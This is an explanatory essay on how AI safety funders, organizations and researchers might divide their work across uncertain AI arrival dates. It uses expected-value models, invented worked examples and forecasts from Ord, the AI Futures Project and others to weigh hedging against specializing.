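# Who should hedge and who should specialize across AI timelines: division of labor in the AI safety field

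## What is a timeline bet, and what is the field's portfolio?

AI safety is the field of researchers, charities, companies and public bodies trying to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Much of their work helps only if it is ready before AI becomes powerful enough to reshape the world, and nobody knows when that will happen. A timeline bet is a commitment of money, staff or a career to work that is useful mainly if such AI arrives within a particular range of dates. A researcher who leaves a doctorate to test safeguards on next year's models has made such a bet, and so has a foundation that pays for a new university department.

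There is a small literature, mostly essays, research notes and forum posts, on whether each actor should make a bet of this kind or spread its effort over many dates. Many of the numbers in it are guesses and some only illustrate an argument, so the reasoning usually deserves more weight than the figures. The older theory behind it comes from economics and the philosophy of science.

### Forecasts as distributions

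An AI timeline is the time until AI has transformative effects on the world. A forecast useful for planning assigns a probability to each year, rather than giving a single year as people often do. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts AI as transformative when a system could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of earlier arrival and a 10% chance of later arrival.

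Ord gives two reasons for such a wide spread. Well-informed people from different fields disagree about the date, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the dissenters are wrong. The dissenters are also less sure than their reputations suggest. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice for early arrival. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he put the chance of this happening by then at only 27%. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His forecast worked out to 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have ignored almost two thirds of the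 probability.

We can divide timelines into short (arrival within about three years), medium (three to ten years) and long (more than ten years). In Ord's figures, about a tenth of the probability is on short timelines and more than half is on long ones.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, gives the earliest dates among the well-documented forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. That milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms top human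 experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

That was a large revision. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, run less than three months earlier, had given that less than a 4% chance. The group had already shortened its timelines earlier in the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues published the November post in a hurry and say it may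 contain modeling errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the same evidence, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post them, have been much steadier. Its question is about when a general AI system will first be publicly announced. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a rival site, a single unified system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can exchange text, images and audio with it. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032 in August 2025, with the middle half of the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. It was September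 2032 in mid-March 2026, according to a copy of the page on the reference site Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in late July, according to Metaculus' own list of questions on AGI (artificial general intelligence). So the median moved three months later in about a year. All these readings predate METR's estimate.

Much later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) compares the panel's answers with those of other groups. The panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, gave a median date for AGI of 2050. The survey set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI to outperform top-tenth professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The institute's June 2026 account, *Experts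 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, adds that the 2050 median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. Without that condition the median would be later.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions rather than real disagreement. An AI that can replace a company's researchers may arrive well before one that outperforms good professionals everywhere at an acceptable price. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labor. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often still disagree.

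Track records give some reason to discount the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. These were near-term forecasts, so the results cannot settle how wrong a date decades away might be. For planning purposes, the credible range still runs from next year to the middle of the century and beyond.

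### Three worlds

The state of the world when AI arrives also depends on the date. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough note that the research organization Forethought published for feedback in January 2026, compares three scenarios. The milestone in each is fully automated AI research and development. This is close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher and may come somewhat before transformative AI in Ord's sense.

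If companies reach it by the end of 2027, the world looks much as it does now. One of today's leading US companies very likely gets there first. Outside software, industries and governments have adopted little AI. The US government has made no major investment in safety research, and there is no binding international agreement. Software improvements probably then increase capabilities further and rapidly, which makes it more likely that one company or government gains a decisive advantage. The safety field is fairly rich, thanks to its investments in AI companies, but it probably can't spend most of that money well in time.

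By the end of 2035, AI at least as capable as today's will have had about a decade to spread. Institutions will have grown used to it, and its effects on science, public debate and the risk of engineered disease will have begun to show. The United States will probably still lead, but China has a substantial chance of leading instead, especially if it has built its own chip supply chain. Other companies, or a government project, may have overtaken today's leaders. Ord notes that 2035 falls in the presidential term after next, possibly with double-digit unemployment and a public far readier to regulate. Forethought expects the pace after automation to be slower than in the 2027 case.

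For the end of 2045, Forethought puts China and the United States about level. AI has long been part of ordinary economic life. The safety field has had about twenty more years to save money and improve its understanding, but it may find few good ways to spend the money if the field is crowded or the important decisions have moved to China. Progress after automation is probably slower still, which might give people a long period to use human-level AI systems for safety work.

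### Payoff lag

Work attaches to one of these worlds mostly through its payoff lag, the time between starting a piece of work and its having an effect. The simplest way to write this down is

expected value = V × (1 − F(L)),

where V is what the work is worth if it comes in time, L is the lag in years, and F(L) is the probability that transformative AI arrives within L years.

Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He estimates that it takes about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait for readers to act on it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Ord once thought it was too late to start another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. The book keeps less of its value under the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating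 AI before 2028. On those numbers, 35–65% of the value is left at the end of 2027, when the author still has years to go.

The formula is crude because it treats late work as worthless and ignores Ord's further point that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favors projects with quick results. Still, he guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain their best about half the time after accounting for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

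A book is medium-length work. Forethought's example of short work is a detailed plan for reducing risk with techniques that are ready today. Ord's example of long work is founding a field. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found one called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. An estimate of Dafoe's impact after only three years would have missed nearly all of this.

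Few projects belong wholly to one band. Forethought notes that people who work on the 2027 scenario also build a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later. In a comment on Ord's essay, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over well to longer ones, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to carry over less well to shorter ones in practice.

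### Who places the bets

Three kinds of actor appear in this literature, and each commits something different. A funder commits money, and can pay in the same year for an emergency plan and for a doctoral program that will produce its first graduates in 2031. It can also bet through its investments, because shares in today's leading AI companies do best if AI comes soon, before a slump or a new rival lowers their value. An organization commits its staff, its research agenda and its reputation. A group that has told the public to expect upheaval by 2027 will have more trouble getting people to listen in 2035. A researcher commits years of working life, and can seldom finish a doctorate while rising through a government department.

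The field's portfolio is all of this effort, sorted by the arrival dates for which it is useful. There is no good inventory of it. Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety lean heavily towards early arrival, perhaps more than is prudent, but he says he isn't sure because the full portfolio is hard to know.

A hedge is work done so that something useful exists if AI arrives in a particular range of dates, even if another range is likelier. Ord uses the word mainly for extra preparation for early arrival, when the world would be least ready, but someone convinced AI will arrive in 2027 can also hedge against 2045. Mowshowitz asks for both kinds of hedge, rejecting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows and any plan with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

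Leverage is how much a given amount of effort would improve the outcome if a particular arrival date turned out to be correct. The expected benefit of aiming at that date is its probability times its leverage. Suppose, for illustration, that short timelines have a 20% chance and long ones 60%. For the two to have equal expected benefit, a month of work aimed at short timelines must do three times as much good if timelines are short as a month aimed at long timelines would do if they are long. Forethought's estimates of leverage differ between funders and people who do the work directly, so two actors with the same forecast could reasonably choose different dates.

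The choice also depends on what other people are doing. Marginal value is the expected benefit of the next unit of effort, given the effort everyone else is making. The usual assumption is diminishing returns, meaning that the more effort already goes into preparing for a range of dates, the less the next unit adds. The tenth team to draft emergency plans for 2027 will normally have less left to do than the first team did.

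On that premise, and with forecasts this wide, the field should probably prepare for early, middle and late arrival. That leaves open how its members should divide the work. Owen Cotton-Barratt has approached this question by considering the whole community's portfolio, in which one person might sensibly work on a single range of dates if others cover the rest. A large foundation could cover every range by itself, but a researcher would have to divide a single career among them.

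## Does every actor need to hedge, or only the field as a whole?

Broadly, only the field as a whole needs to hedge, provided that each actor is small relative to the field, wants much the same thing as the others, and has some idea of what they are doing. A researcher who plans a whole career around one range of AI timelines may do more good than one who divides it among several, even though it would be reckless for the whole field to plan around a single range. The argument can be made in a few lines of algebra, and most of the disagreement is about whether those conditions hold.

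### The model

Let i stand for a range of arrival dates: short, medium or long. The expected value of everything the field does is

V = Σ pᵢ × λᵢ × g(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that transformative AI arrives in range i, λᵢ is the leverage of work aimed at that range, and xᵢ is the total effort that everyone together devotes to it. The function g turns effort into results, and it is concave, the mathematical form of diminishing returns.

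The marginal value of effort in range i is pᵢ × λᵢ × g′(xᵢ), where g′ is the slope of g. If marginal value is higher in one range than in another, the field gains by moving someone from the lower range to the higher one. The best spread therefore makes marginal values equal in every range where anyone works.

One worker's year hardly changes xᵢ, so it hardly changes the marginal values either. The value of her year is then an average of the three marginal values, weighted by the time she spends on each range. An average can't exceed the largest of the values in it, so she does the most good by spending the whole year on the range where marginal value is highest.

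The ideal division of workers across timelines depends heavily on how steeply returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that returns are logarithmic. If nobody knows whether a problem will take ten worker-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. The next worker is then worth half as much in a range of timelines with twice as many people. Under this assumption, the ideal number of workers in each range is proportional to its probability times its leverage. Cotton-Barratt cautions that a different rate of diminishing returns could change his conclusions substantially.

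### A field of a thousand workers

This example uses invented figures for a field of 1,000 workers, with logarithmic returns and equal leverage in every range (λ = 1). The value of adding one more worker to a range is the range's probability divided by the number of people already in it.

| Timelines | Probability | Workers now | Value of one more worker | Workers a large funder should add | Workers afterwards |
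|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.3 | 600 | 0.0005 | 0 | 600 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 300 | 0.00133 | 214 | 514 |
| Long | 0.3 | 100 | 0.003 | 286 | 386 |

A newcomer should work only on long timelines. Her work adds more than twice as much there as on medium timelines, even though medium timelines are more likely, and six times as much as on short ones. If she split her time 30/40/30 across short, medium and long timelines to match their probabilities, she would add 0.3 × 0.0005 + 0.4 × 0.00133 + 0.3 × 0.003, or about 0.0016, roughly half of the 0.003 she would add by working only on long timelines. If she copied the field's 60/30/10 split, she would add only 0.001.

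Now suppose a funder can pay for 500 more workers. The first few it adds to the long range are worth nearly 0.003 each, but once that range has 225 people, the next one is worth only 0.00133, the same as in the medium range. From there the funder should add to both, keeping three long-range workers for every four medium-range ones. When the money runs out, another worker in either range is still worth about 0.0008, compared with 0.0005 in the short range, so the short range gets none of the new workers.

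The funder therefore does best by filling the gaps in the field's existing spread, which raises V by 0.62. Dividing the 500 workers 30/40/30 would raise it by 0.55, putting them all on long timelines by 0.54, and copying the existing 60/30/10 split by 0.41. An actor this large does worse if it specializes completely or if it hedges without accounting for everyone else's work.

An actor adding up to 125 workers should put them all in the long range. One adding between 125 and 1,000 should split them between the long and medium ranges, and one adding more than 1,000 should use all three. So in this example an organization with a staff of 50 should specialize, like a single researcher. If the field had started at 300/400/300, one more worker would add the same 0.001 in every range, and a newcomer could ignore timelines and choose by skill.

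The recommendation to choose long timelines is less secure than the one to pick a single range. If returns diminish more gently, with results growing as the square root of effort, the newcomer should still choose long timelines, but splitting her time would keep 73% of the value instead of 53%. If returns did not diminish at all, she and everyone else should choose the medium range because it is the most likely.

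Carry-over between ranges matters more. The table counts each worker towards only one range, but Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to be useful on longer ones too. Suppose a fraction of each short-timeline worker's effort also counts towards the medium and long ranges, and nothing carries over in the other direction. The medium and long ranges then receive more effort than the table shows, and a newcomer to the short range helps with all three. If the fraction is 30%, she does equally well working on short or long timelines. If it is higher, she should join the 600 people working on short timelines.

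Unequal leverage could have the same effect. In his comment on *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt advises most people to focus on short timelines. This is partly because it is easier to target work at a world that has changed little, and partly because he thinks early arrival is riskier, which he believes gives most work more leverage. He puts about a 25% chance on AI research being fully automated within two and a half years, close to the example's figure for short timelines. With the example's headcounts and no carry-over, leverage would have to be six times higher on short timelines than on long ones to justify his advice. Forethought judges that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the highest leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work best at the shorter end.

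### Why an investor's reasons don't carry over

The word "hedge" comes from finance, and so does the feeling that a prudent person never puts everything in one place. An investor spreads her savings because losing half of them would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would help, and a stranger's gains don't make up for her losses.

An altruist is in a different position, because in the model returns diminish with the total effort on each range, not with any one person's share of it. If AI arrives in 2028, the work of the newcomer who chose long timelines will have come too late, but 600 other people will have been preparing for 2028. She may still mind, and Cotton-Barratt remarked in a 2015 report that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look like a waste afterwards. That is a reason to expect too few volunteers for unlikely dates, and perhaps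 to give those who volunteer some security and credit, but it doesn't make their work less valuable in expectation.

The same reasoning applies to money. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, a forum essay, points out that the funds available to a charity depend mostly on how the average donor's investments perform, and little on any one donor's. *Doing good together*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, concludes that if one large donor mainly holds Facebook shares, the others should avoid them, and that a donor's own holdings can reasonably be less diversified than a financial adviser would like. The essayist Brian Tomasik adds that this depends on the number of funders. If a charity has many possible funders, at least a few will probably do well, so each can take risks. A start-up charity with only a few funders needs them to be more careful.

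Risks that everyone shares give even small actors a reason to hedge. If most donors hold shares in AI companies, a slump will shrink all their budgets at once. A small donor can help protect the field's total funding by holding something that does well when AI companies do badly, much as the newcomer chooses long timelines because the others haven't.

Investors can also buy a small slice of the whole market, which is a sensible default because prices already reflect what other investors think. AI safety has no prices that rise when too many researchers prepare for the same range of timelines. A researcher who divides their work across timelines in the same proportions as the field therefore also copies the field's mistakes.

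Some philosophers think altruists may also be averse to risk. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak argues that avoiding risk or ambiguity (roughly, unknown probabilities) can be a good reason to divide a donation among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. How far this supports splitting a career depends on which risk a person wants to avoid. Splitting suits someone who worries that her own work will come to nothing. Someone who worries that nobody will have prepared for AI arriving late should probably work on that scenario full-time, because that is where one more person reduces the danger most.

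### Main scenarios and deadlines

In a talk to effective altruists, Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued for thinking about the whole community's portfolio. He first considered some simpler rules. Doing things that seem generically good on every timeline is a bad strategy, he argued, because people notice some of the best opportunities only when they have a concrete scenario in mind. Preparing for the most likely scenario ignores leverage. Choosing the scenario with the highest product of probability and leverage is better, and in theory it would lead everyone to the right choice if they all did the analysis properly and kept updating it as others acted. But leverage falls as people take the best opportunities, and one person may have good opportunities on several timelines.

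He suggested that the community discuss the probabilities, leverage and diminishing returns together, and form a view of the ideal portfolio. Each person can then ask how the community's actual portfolio differs from the ideal and what they could do to correct that. Most projects should have a main scenario, and perhaps an individual's whole body of work should too.

Cotton-Barratt added that a project aimed at one scenario should avoid doing harm in the others. For example, if the field announced that AI would definitely arrive in five years and it took 25, the field would lose its audience. The model doesn't include this kind of harm, because a worker in it can add to one range without subtracting from another. In the model's example, a short-timeline worker who set the long range back by just a sixth of one person's effort would do no net good.

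Siméon Campos (writing as simeon_c, 2022) reached a similar division of labor for a different reason. His *AGI Timelines in Governance* compares policies suited to AGI arriving before and after 2030. A commenter, alexrjl, objected that it is close to indefensible to "have a timeline" at all, rather than a distribution. Campos agreed for the movement as a whole. Although his own timelines were fairly short, he wanted funders to hedge for long ones, for example by funding AI safety work in China, and he thought large actors should keep their full distribution in mind. But he considered planning for a whole distribution too demanding for individuals, and even for organizations, and thought they should probably aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year.

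His argument is about the effort planning takes, so it doesn't depend on knowing how crowded each range is. It also doesn't help people choose a year. If everyone in the example picked the most likely range, they would all go to medium timelines, where a newcomer adds less than half as much value as on long ones. It helps to ask instead, as alexrjl suggests, which strategies will turn out to have been useful if AI arrives in 2030, because a person can work on that question without believing that 2030 is the most likely date.

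The 80,000 Hours guide turns Cotton-Barratt's idea into a procedure for people in any community with shared aims. They list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out the ideal allocation of people among them, and then ask how one person could best move the community towards it. "Single-player" thinking, by contrast, holds everyone else's actions fixed. 80,000 Hours roughly guesses that the ideal allocation would have 40% of people in the most effective area, even if everyone agreed which area that was. The guide's percentages are for causes such as pandemics and AI, not AI arrival dates, and it says they could easily be off by ten points or more.

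The model also understates the case for concentrating, because it assumes that the hundredth hour on a subject is no more productive than the first. Todd (2017) observed in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* that everyone in a group of two or three has to be a generalist, whereas each person in a community of 10,000 can become an expert. 80,000 Hours admits that it once pushed people too hard towards flexible careers such as consulting. It now suggests a modest shift towards specializing, perhaps a few more years of specialist training than they would otherwise have done.

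Research can follow the same pattern when the uncertainty is about something other than dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) calls the work of MIRI, a research institute, somewhat controversial but useful because it relies on a combination of assumptions that other groups are not exploring. The paper treats keeping the field varied as a job for grantmakers.

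### Guessing where the gaps are

The newcomer in the example knows the headcounts, but a real one would have to guess. That uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting her time. Suppose the long range is equally likely to contain 100 workers or 700. One more worker there is worth 0.003 in the first case and about 0.0004 in the second. The average is about 0.0017, which is still higher than the value of one more in the medium range.

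If she had averaged the headcounts first, she would have got 400 workers and a value of 0.00075, and mistakenly chosen the medium range. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point in a 2015 report, that the quantity to average is one divided by the effort. A range is somewhat more attractive when its headcount is uncertain, because it might be nearly empty.

Because xᵢ covers all the useful work that will ever go into preparing for that range, today's headcount is also the wrong number to use if many more people will join before AI arrives. In the example, the long range stops being the best choice once its expected total passes 225, and becomes worse than even the short range once that total passes 600. A newcomer therefore needs to estimate how much work people who join later will do.

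The 2015 report shows how much can depend on such a view. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that, using estimates from colleagues at the institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as well aimed if AI came early, and that the later problem would get ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival looked about three times as valuable. But individual estimates of the last factor ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4 the product is about 0.5, which favors work on late arrival, and at 30 it is about 10. His second calculation, in which present work attracts more work later, also favored work on late arrival.

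Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. This is probably more useful than the headcounts to someone with a strong offer.

The plans of large funders matter too. If the funder in the example is about to add its 500 workers, the newcomer will be worth about 0.0008 on long timelines, not 0.003, and she would do equally well on medium ones. If she considered only the field's current staff, she would overestimate her contribution almost fourfold, so one conversation with the funder might help her more than a careful survey of that staff.

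This makes information valuable to everyone. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough rule, that a community should spend 5–30% of its resources on learning more, through research or by trying new approaches. Few individuals would spend that much for their own benefit, but a finding about a neglected range of timelines can change what many other people work on.

### Whose effort counts

The formula adds everyone's work together as if they shared an aim. Cotton-Barratt's report weights effort by its relevance, and people can disagree sharply about the weights. Suppose the newcomer thinks most of the 600 people preparing for short timelines are doing useless work. If she counts fewer than 100 of them as useful, the short range will look the emptiest to her, and she should join it.

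A commenter on *Broad Timelines* disputes Ord's impression that the field already has a strong hedge against early arrival. The commenter argues that too many people are trying to prevent misalignment and too few are trying to delay powerful AI, which the commenter considers the better response to short timelines. The commenter also complains that researchers working on AI's other problems almost never ask how anyone would solve them if time were short. Ord and the commenter could agree on how many people do each kind of work and still disagree about whether the field has a hedge.

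Shared aims also affect how much someone achieves by taking a job that another person would have filled. In the 80,000 Hours guide, Amy takes a post that Bob would otherwise have taken. On a single-player analysis, she has achieved little. But if Bob shares her aims, he is now free to do the next most useful thing, and she should count some of that as her own effect. She gets no such credit if Bob would instead leave the field for an unrelated job. A newcomer with good reasons to work on short timelines may therefore help work on long timelines indirectly, by freeing a colleague who is willing to move to it.

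This only works among people who trust each other's motives and are willing to change plans. The guide's two extremes are a fully responsive community, in which everyone would switch to any sufficiently good job, and a community that never adjusts. AI safety is surely somewhere in between. A doctoral student is unlikely to leave a laboratory because a stranger has joined the field, so assuming that everyone else will stay where they are may be a fair approximation for a year or two.

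### How small is small?

Actors who make up much of the field have the weakest case for leaving the hedge to others. According to 80,000 Hours, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money given under the banner of effective altruism. (It is also 80,000 Hours' largest funder.) That doesn't mean it supplies most AI safety funding. But wherever a single funder pays for most of the work, how it spreads its money across timelines largely determines how the field is spread, so it can't assume that someone else will cover the dates it leaves out.

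An actor can be large through its influence, not just its budget. A career adviser may have a staff of ten, but if 500 people follow the same recommendation, the adviser faces the same problem as a large funder and should give different people different advice. Ord therefore asks career advisers and movement builders, as well as funders, to think about the shape of the whole portfolio. In the example, the advice to work on long timelines is right for the first 125 people who take it.

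## When should a single organization or person hedge anyway?

A small actor usually does the most good by putting all its time into the range of AI arrival dates where extra work is worth most. This assumes that a year of work helps only if AI arrives within one range of dates. But some skills and equipment are useful whenever AI arrives, and some bets harm other people's work or the person who made them if the date is wrong. Each of these can give a researcher or a small organization a reason to hedge, though often a weaker one than it first appears.

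### Skills that are useful on more than one date

Suppose a graduate can learn one of two skills. The narrow one, say testing the safeguards on this year's models, is worth 10 if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives later. The broad one, say computer security, is worth 7 if AI arrives early and 5 if it arrives later. If p is the probability of early arrival, the narrow skill has an expected value of 10p and the broad one 7p + 5(1 − p). The narrow skill is better only if p is above 62.5%.

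Few forecasters are that confident. Toby Ord gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, which makes the broad skill worth 5.2 and the narrow skill worth 1. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, and only the very top of that range favors the narrow skill. These payoffs are invented, and a real person would have to estimate them as marginal values. A shortage of people preparing for late arrival would raise the 5, and a surplus of people preparing for early arrival would lower the 10 and the 7.

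The graduate doesn't need to dislike risk to choose the broad skill. It gives her 7 on one date and 5 on the other because the same training is useful in both cases. If she instead split her time equally between the narrow skill and an equally good specialty for late arrival, she would get 5 on either date. This reason to hedge applies only where such a broad skill exists.

### Changing course later

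The 62.5% threshold also depends on the assumption that the graduate can never change course. The table uses invented payoffs again to show how the threshold changes if she can.

| What she can do later | Narrow skill (early / late) | Broad skill (early / late) | Narrow is better if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 / 0 | 7 / 5 | 62.5% |
| Retrain from the narrow skill if AI is late | 10 / 4 | 7 / 5 | 25% |
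| Retrain from the narrow skill, or specialize from the broad one, if AI is late | 10 / 4 | 7 / 8 | 57% |
| The same, with enough warning to specialize for early arrival too | 10 / 4 | 8 / 8 | 67% |

Easy retraining makes a narrow skill a much better bet, because someone whose bet fails can start a second career. But a broad skill is also a good starting point for specializing later, and most of the narrow skill's gain disappears once that is included in the table. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide after learning more "option value".

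Someone who wrongly bets that AI will arrive early has time to retrain, but someone who wrongly bets that it will arrive late may not. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of someone who plans to take a computer science degree, then a doctorate in machine learning, and then go into research. He said that person is already too late if AI is less than ten years away. Other things being equal, this asymmetry favors trying the short-timeline job first.

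Option value also depends on getting new evidence while there is still time to act on it. Forecasts sometimes change in jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) cites a repeated survey that asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Someone who kept her options open for those first six years would have learned almost nothing from the survey in that time. If AI does arrive within three years, clear evidence may come too late for anyone to learn a new skill, so the last row of the table is probably the least realistic.

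Staying flexible can also reduce how much someone contributes. In the first row, the graduate who chooses the broad skill gives up 3 of the 10 points she could have contributed if AI came early. Someone who stays broad should be able to name the evidence that would make her specialize, and roughly when she expects to see it. If she can't, she is probably giving up impact to keep an option she will never use.

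### Damage to other people's work

A failed bet normally wastes only the effort that went into it, but some do more harm. One example, which Cotton-Barratt warned about, is announcing that AI is definitely five years away. He doubted that this would be the right response even if AI were that close. If AI took 25 years to arrive, he expected many people to stop listening after 15. Everyone preparing for the later date, including people who had never made the claim, would then have a smaller audience for the remaining ten years.

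Let G be the good an action does if AI arrives early, and H the harm it does if AI arrives later. The action is worth taking only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × H, where p is the chance of early arrival. If that chance is 20%, the good has to be more than four times the harm. Someone who puts the chance at 60% will accept harm up to one and a half times the good. Overconfidence is more dangerous here than in choosing a research topic, because other people bear much of the harm.

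Commenting on Siméon Campos's post on AI governance, alexrjl raised a similar objection to "plays for variance", which are gambles that make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. alexrjl argued that these tend to look good only to people who are far too confident in their timelines, because on a more balanced forecast the gain if AI moves quickly doesn't outweigh the expected harm if it doesn't. alexrjl also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups could each launch a risky campaign and nine rightly judge it a mistake, it still goes ahead if the tenth is too optimistic.

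Campos disagreed, even for the movement as a whole. Funders often have to decide whether to back a good but not ideal project. With plenty of time, they can wait a couple of years for better founders, but he thought AI safety doesn't have that time and that its funders are probably too cautious. He accepted that high-variance strategies aren't right for everyone.

His example is mostly about wasted money, though. If a mediocre project fails, its funder may lose only the grant, but a false alarm makes it harder for other people to be heard. When time is short, a funder can reasonably risk wasting more money while still refusing to risk false alarms.

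People and organizations can usually avoid this kind of harm without dividing their effort. A group can spend all its time on early arrival and still say that AI *may* come within five years, not that it *will*. Careful wording takes far less effort than a second research program, so even the most specialized actor should check what effects its work would have if AI arrived at a different time. Where wording can't remove the danger, as with a rushed law that would be hard to repeal, the group should at least consult people preparing for later arrival before acting.

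### Surviving a lost bet

A researcher who leaves a doctorate for an emergency project may find it hard to return, and an organization known for one prediction may lose its funders if that prediction proves wrong. These risks can be reason enough for the people involved to hedge, since they need an income and aren't obliged to stake their careers on an expected-value calculation. Whether the field should also want them to hedge depends on what it would lose if they failed.

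Suppose an organization prepares only for AI arriving early, and there is a 70% chance that AI arrives later. If the organization survived until then, its further work would be worth 6 units. A second program, useful if AI arrives later, would cut the organization's risk of closing before then by 50 percentage points. This program would add 0.7 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.1 units of expected value, so it is worth running if it reduces the expected value of the organization's work on early arrival by less than that.

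But when an organization closes, some of its staff and donors will move to others in the same field. If they would do two-thirds of the lost work there, the second program saves only 0.7. A program that costs 1 would then be a mistake for the field, though the organization's director might still want it. Survival is a stronger reason to hedge when an organization has something others couldn't easily rebuild, such as a government's trust or a team that took ten years to assemble.

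A funder may also be able to insure a researcher's bet more cheaply than she could hedge it herself. It could promise her two years' salary for retraining if AI hasn't arrived by an agreed date. She could then prepare full-time for early arrival, and the funder would pay nothing if AI came by that date. But if it didn't, everyone who had bet on early arrival would claim at about the same time, so the funder would need to keep money in reserve.

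### One team and two horizons

One organization can sometimes run programs for two ranges of AI timelines with few extra resources, because the programs share computers, managers or specialists. But each program needs a minimum number of people to produce anything, and a small organization may not have enough for two.

Suppose an organization has 40 people, and each program needs 12 of them for management, computing and other support. One program leaves 28 people for research, and two separate programs leave 16. If nine of the 12 support staff can serve both programs, 25 people are left for research. Adding the second program therefore reduces the research staff by 43% if the programs share no support staff, but by only 11% if they share nine. In an organization of 100 people, the reductions are 14% and 3%. In an organization of 15, one program leaves three researchers and two programs leave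 none, even if they share support staff.

A low cost isn't enough to justify a second program. Even an organization of 100 people may be too small to use up the best opportunities for one range of timelines, so it needs another reason to think its researchers would do about as much good working on a second range. That reason could be an unusual opportunity, or a result from the first program that needs only a little more work to be useful later.

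An organization that wants both a short-term and a long-term result also has to decide whether to pursue them together or one after the other. Suppose the whole staff could finish a short-term tool in two years and a long-term system in six. If they build the tool first, it is ready in year two and the system in year eight. If they instead split into two equal teams, and everyone moves to the system once the tool is done, the tool is ready in year four and the system still in year eight. Working in parallel therefore delays the tool without finishing the system sooner. Parallel work makes sense only when the staff are not interchangeable, or when the long project has steps that extra people can't speed up.

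### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

An April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sets out a safety strategy that allows for uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive. They consider it plausible that powerful AI, such as a system at least as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, will arrive by 2030. Because it might come soon, they want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that the company could put in place quickly if it had to. They focus on measures that fit easily into how companies already build models. They say other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

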